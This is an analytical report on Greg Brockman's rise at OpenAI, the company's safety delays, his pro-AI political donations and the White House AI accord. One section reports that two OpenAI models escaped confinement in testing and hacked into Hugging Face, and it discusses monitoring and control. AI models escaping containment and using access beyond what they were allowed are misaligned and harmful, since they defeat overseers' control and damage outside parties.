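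By August he was in effect running OpenAI day to day, Hayden Field wrote in The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. His responsibilities included ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, business products, advertising and the construction of computing infrastructure. Altman concentrated on long-term direction and the company's planned stock market listing. Simo had not come back, and several other executives had left since April. Brockman told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that she would be leaving after eight months in the job, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

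Field traced Brockman's rise partly to 2023, when his resignation showed Altman that he could trust him. She did not think Brockman had planned his rise, since he mostly took over the duties of people who left. She also thought his engineering background suited a company trying to expand quickly. Her explanation is plausible, though it rests on her reading of the two men's relationship.

She also expected him to face hard choices over computing power, because OpenAI's researchers complain of getting too little while its product teams want all of it. Leike made a similar complaint in 2024. Brockman now has a large say in how computing power is divided, and he is also responsible for the products that compete with research for it.

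### Security before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped confinement during internal testing and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Toner (2026) wrote that it was an open secret that AI developers had long expected such an incident, which, if true, would make it hard for OpenAI to claim it was surprised.

Brockman first described the attack as a sign of the times and told Fortune (2026) that "putting these tools in defenders' hands is very important". In August he acknowledged on his blog that OpenAI had "underestimated" what its models could do in real cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. The same article noted that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing that risk.

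Brockman's post *The Defender's Window* also gave reasons for optimism. He wrote that AI will help attackers find old flaws in software, but will also help defenders find and fix them. He thought defenders might eventually have the advantage, because models could learn to write more secure code and to prove mathematically that software is safe. He called the present a "window" because defenders can use the most capable models before attackers get equivalents.

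Stratechery put the obvious objection to him in September. If OpenAI had seen this coming, why had it not checked its own defences earlier? Brockman gave several answers:

- OpenAI had confined the models, but they found "very creative" ways out.
- The industry's instinct to restrict access to models with strong hacking skills had cost defenders time.
- Earlier models would have found far fewer weaknesses, though he conceded that "a couple of months ago could have also been the time" to start.
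- Early in 2026 OpenAI had assigned some of its best engineers to build a much more secure testing environment.

He added that OpenAI had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and used Astra to search its own systems for flaws.

The response after July was substantial, but Brockman's explanation of what happened before it is weaker. Engineers can test whether a confined system has a route to the internet without waiting for a more capable model to help them. He mentioned the secure testing environment but did not explain why it failed to prevent the escape. His admission in his August post that OpenAI misjudged its models explains the failure better than his claim that earlier action would have achieved less. That misjudgment is also hard to reconcile with the "world-class security" that he and Altman said in 2024 OpenAI would need.

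### Safety as a limit on development

OpenAI did keep the other commitment in its 2024 statement, that safety could delay a release. In August 2026 it slowed the launch of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of risk in its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and postponed its largest planned run of that kind, according to The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?*. The delays put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since it was competing with Anthropic and preparing to go public. But it was also rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, so outsiders could not yet know how strict the next version would be.

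When Astra launched in September 2026, Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". He said OpenAI set standards for each and wanted them to advance together with capability. This differs from Leike's view in 2024 that safety had fallen behind products. The August delays support Brockman's description of 2026, but they do not show that Leike was wrong about 2024.

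Brockman also said that human judgment, oversight and control were critical "to maintain forever". He made no exception for a time when AI might be wiser than people. But he does not think a person must understand everything an AI system does. With a month left before a chip design deadline, OpenAI's engineers let a model keep improving the design instead of studying the changes it had already made. They could do this because they could check automatically that the design still worked, and they read the changes afterwards.

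That is a reasonable way to keep control of a chip design, where engineers can specify what counts as correct, but it is harder to apply to an AI system acting in the world, where people may not know in advance which mistakes to check for. The interviewer asked whether giving AI systems fewer rules would eventually make them uncontrollable. Brockman replied that OpenAI could see a way to keep its models "monitorable", meaning that people could observe what they did, and that it was proceeding step by step. He did not explain how monitoring would guarantee permanent control.

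He was equally firm that powerful AI should not stay "locked up forever in a small number of labs", because distributing power broadly was part of OpenAI's mission. He made a similar point in a 2016 email to Musk about keeping bad actors in check. But he now expects attackers to get dangerous capabilities too, so he wants defenders to have them first. OpenAI keeps Astra's weights private, so people still need its permission to use the model.

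## Why did Brockman start funding pro-AI politics, and why did he withhold a second $25 million?

Brockman called for government oversight of the most advanced AI more than two years before he became a major political donor. He testified about AGI at a House science committee hearing in June 2018. In May 2023 he, Altman and Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, the proposal he was referring to when he later reminded Leike that OpenAI had called for international governance early on.

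The three men wanted an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most capable AI projects, require audits and restrict what developers released. Projects below a high threshold of capability would need no licences or audits. They suggested that companies could first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and that individual countries could then impose them.

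NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, an analysis of campaign finance records, describes Brockman as a past advocate of minimal regulation. That fits his 2023 position on ordinary AI systems, but he wanted more oversight of the most powerful ones. His donations therefore raise the question of whether he was paying to block the kind of oversight he had asked for.

### The gifts

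US law lets a person give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, but it cannot give them money or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Donald Trump, and to Leading the Future (LTF), a super PAC that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry.

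| Recipient | Date | Amount | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGA Inc. | 12 September 2025 | $25 million | Yes |
| LTF | Autumn 2025 | $25 million | Yes |
| LTF | Promised for early 2026 | $25 million | No |

The couple split both payments evenly, according to The Independent (for MAGA Inc.) and NOTUS (for LTF). The payments totaled $50 million. The Information reported $75 million because it counted the full $50 million promised to LTF as paid.

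The MAGA Inc. gift made up about a quarter of the $102 million the group raised in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). Brockman was probably the group's largest donor only in that half of the year. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) called him its largest donor of 2025, but NOTUS counted $30 million from the company behind Crypto.com since Trump returned to office.

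Neither spouse had given anything close to these sums before. NOTUS found that Brockman's largest earlier federal gift was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in September 2016. Attack of the Fanboy, citing an interview in *Wired*, reports $5,400 to the same campaign, which may combine two gifts of $2,700. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, published in late September 2026, listed only the couple's 2025 gift to MAGA Inc., though that does not rule out a later one.

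### Leading the Future

LTF launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments and a plan to support both Democrats and Republicans, Fortune (2025) reported. The political consultants Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run it. They modelled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Particle News. LTF passes much of its money to two affiliated super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

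LTF's other main funders are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both pairs of donors gave equal amounts in 2025, but Andreessen and Horowitz then gave more and the Brockmans did not. By 31 March 2026, LTF's main super PAC had raised $75.5 million, including $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

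LTF wants light regulation and preemption, a single federal law that would override state laws on AI. It says it opposes rules that would stifle AI or help China. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that LTF has also campaigned against candidates who want to pause building data centres.

Preemption can be consistent with Brockman's 2023 proposal. Someone who wants an international inspectorate for the most powerful AI can reasonably think that the fifty states are the wrong bodies to regulate it. The two positions conflict if Congress overrides state laws without passing strong rules of its own, because even the largest developers would then face less oversight than before.

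### The campaign against Alex Bores

The conflict was clearest in LTF's main target, the race for New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Brockman had wanted an international body to inspect this kind of company. LTF spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

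Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept analysis that gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. That was over 40 percent of what the two networks spent in that year's primaries.

Bores, whom LTF opposed, finished second to Micah Lasher. It is hard to say that LTF's spending decided the race, since Bores's supporters spent almost twice as much. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so LTF did not defeat Bores's cause. Bores told The Intercept that he thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

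### The November results

LTF was more cautious in the general election. It spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, through two of its super PACs, to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent money and results were available by the next morning. The super PACs' side lost nine. This is weak evidence about LTF because the crypto industry supplied most of the money. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) argued that these groups inflate their success rates by backing candidates who were always going to win. The same criticism applies to LTF's safe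 seats.

The results do not show that voters rejected LTF's policies. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress, and in a year like that many Republicans would have lost even without the AI industry's help. Local votes on data centres were more direct evidence of public hostility, as voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In October, Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

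### Brockman's reasons

Brockman first explained his political funding in a post on New Year's Eve 2025. He wrote that he and his wife had begun "getting involved politically", and that "the United States must work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs". He thought this was necessary to develop AI responsibly at home and keep the country competitive.

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, Brockman told *Wired* in February 2026 that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. In a Pew survey from September 2025, 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Brockman presented himself as apolitical and described the gifts as part of OpenAI's mission to make AI benefit everyone, a mission he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures".

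His reasons explain the gift to LTF well, because a donor who fears that voters will turn politicians against AI has a motive to help politicians who favour it. Those reasons fit the gift to MAGA Inc. less well, since that group supports Trump on every issue and wasn't set up to improve AI's reputation. The most natural connection is that Trump's administration makes federal AI policy, so its goodwill is valuable to an AI company.

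An editor at The Information drew the same conclusion more bluntly, writing that Brockman had apparently never held strong political beliefs and that the donations looked like "an opportunistic bid to win favor" with Trump. In the autumn of 2025 the Brockmans attended three White House dinners, including a state dinner for the Saudi crown prince. OpenAI also had much to gain from federal policy, since it was building large data centres and had benefited from light regulation. None of this proves that the Brockmans got anything specific in return, and Brockman may sincerely believe that what helps OpenAI also serves its mission. But MAGA Inc. can still spend the gifts on politics, even if they are called apolitical.

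### Objections from staff, users and campaigners

*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some OpenAI employees saw the LTF gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation. Brockman replied that he had given in a personal capacity. In a May interview, he added that he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions, though Stan does not report which ones he disagreed with.

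OpenAI itself gave LTF no money, so there is a real distinction between Brockman and the company. But outsiders can't easily rely on it, because his fortune is mostly his stake in OpenAI, he runs much of the company, and LTF opposes laws that would apply to the company. Employees could worry that their president was helping to weaken the rules for their own work even if they didn't think OpenAI was secretly directing LTF.

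Users objected more to the gift to Trump. A campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and by June it said that 700,000 had pledged to do so. Even if all of them cancelled, they would be less than 0.1% of the billion users Brockman claimed that September. The boycott probably hurt OpenAI's reputation more than its revenue.

Some of the anger concerned Trump's immigration policy. After federal agents killed two people in Minnesota in January 2026, *Wired* asked Brockman about the deaths. He did not comment on them directly and answered that "AI is a uniting technology". Gizmodo dismissed this as public relations. The answer avoided the objection that he had helped fund the political operation of the president responsible for those agents.

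Supporters of regulation complained instead that LTF was using a few rich donors' money to remove lawmakers who wanted safeguards. In September, around 100 Democratic campaign workers signed a letter urging party leaders to refuse its money. LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the group was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

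Objections to industry money as such also apply to Anthropic, which gave $20 million to the nonprofit behind Public First's super PACs. The disagreement is mainly about what the money is for. A separate dispute over disclosure concerns only LTF. The Intercept reported that LTF had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. LTF did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

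### OpenAI distances itself

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had never given to a super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded PAC (OpenAI, 2026). It mentioned the Brockmans' support for LTF and said that they had acted on their own behalf. It also said that it did not direct LTF or have "visibility into their operations".

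OpenAI wrote, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI." It said it supported thoughtful regulation, rigorous testing of powerful systems and strong safety standards. It also said advocacy groups should not use "astroturfing", which means professionally organised campaigns made to look like spontaneous public opinion. OpenAI did not accuse LTF of this. Still, a company comfortable with its president's political project would have had little reason to publish such a statement, and OpenAI admitted that employees' donations "can raise questions about what OpenAI believes".

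Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had given employees a preview of the post that day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). About ten days later, Brockman told employees in a Slack message that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and distracting people there, and that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

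### The missing payment

Brockman did not announce this publicly. LTF had told The New York Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, but the Brockmans did not pay it in that quarter or the next. The Times revealed the Slack message on 30 September. The Wall Street Journal published its own account, and Lovely's account followed in Semafor on 2 October. The Brockmans' representative and LTF declined to comment to the Times.

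According to Lovely's headline, employees forced the reversal. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes LTF, attributed it to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. The Alliance has an interest in claiming a victory, but Brockman's message broadly supports its explanation, because the only problem he mentioned was LTF's effect on the company and its staff.

In July, some of OpenAI's staff announced that they were giving the Guardrails Alliance over $200,000 between them, and the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Both events came after Brockman's Slack message, so neither can explain it, though they may have made him less likely to reconsider. The first missed deadline passed in March, before OpenAI's statement. He may already have had doubts by then, or he may simply have been late and then decided not to pay.

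The best-supported explanation for withholding the money is that LTF was doing too much harm to OpenAI and to his standing with its employees. His remark in May about LTF's spending suggests that he also disagreed somewhat with how it operated. Nothing in the message suggests that he had changed his mind about regulation. He did not criticise preemption or the campaign against Bores, then in its final weeks, and the phrase "at this time" left him free to give again.

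Withholding the money probably did little to weaken LTF. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm had given another $25 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and LTF finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day before the Times published its report, Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whom Brockman had faced in court that spring. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of control that companies developing the most advanced models should establish:

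1. Internal controls that track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also prevent models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
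4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) noted that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that existing safeguards had not always worked. OpenAI's model had got around one of these safeguards to reach Hugging Face.

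Signing the accord was consistent with funding LTF, which opposes strict laws and wants one national approach. The accord is national but isn't a law, so a company that ignores its auditor faces no legal penalty under it. The AI industry could cite the accord as a reason for states not to pass strict AI laws of their own. The accord also resembles the voluntary first step that Brockman proposed in 2023, but it lacks the outside authority that he then wanted to inspect companies and restrict what they release.

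The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. OpenAI has gone further. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that it supported two bipartisan bills that would force AI labs to undergo independent audits. LTF could accept a federal audit law if it also preempted state laws and otherwise kept rules light. If Congress instead required audits and left state laws like the RAISE Act in place, OpenAI would get the audits it says it supports, but LTF would not get preemption, the main thing Brockman's $25 million was meant to help it win.
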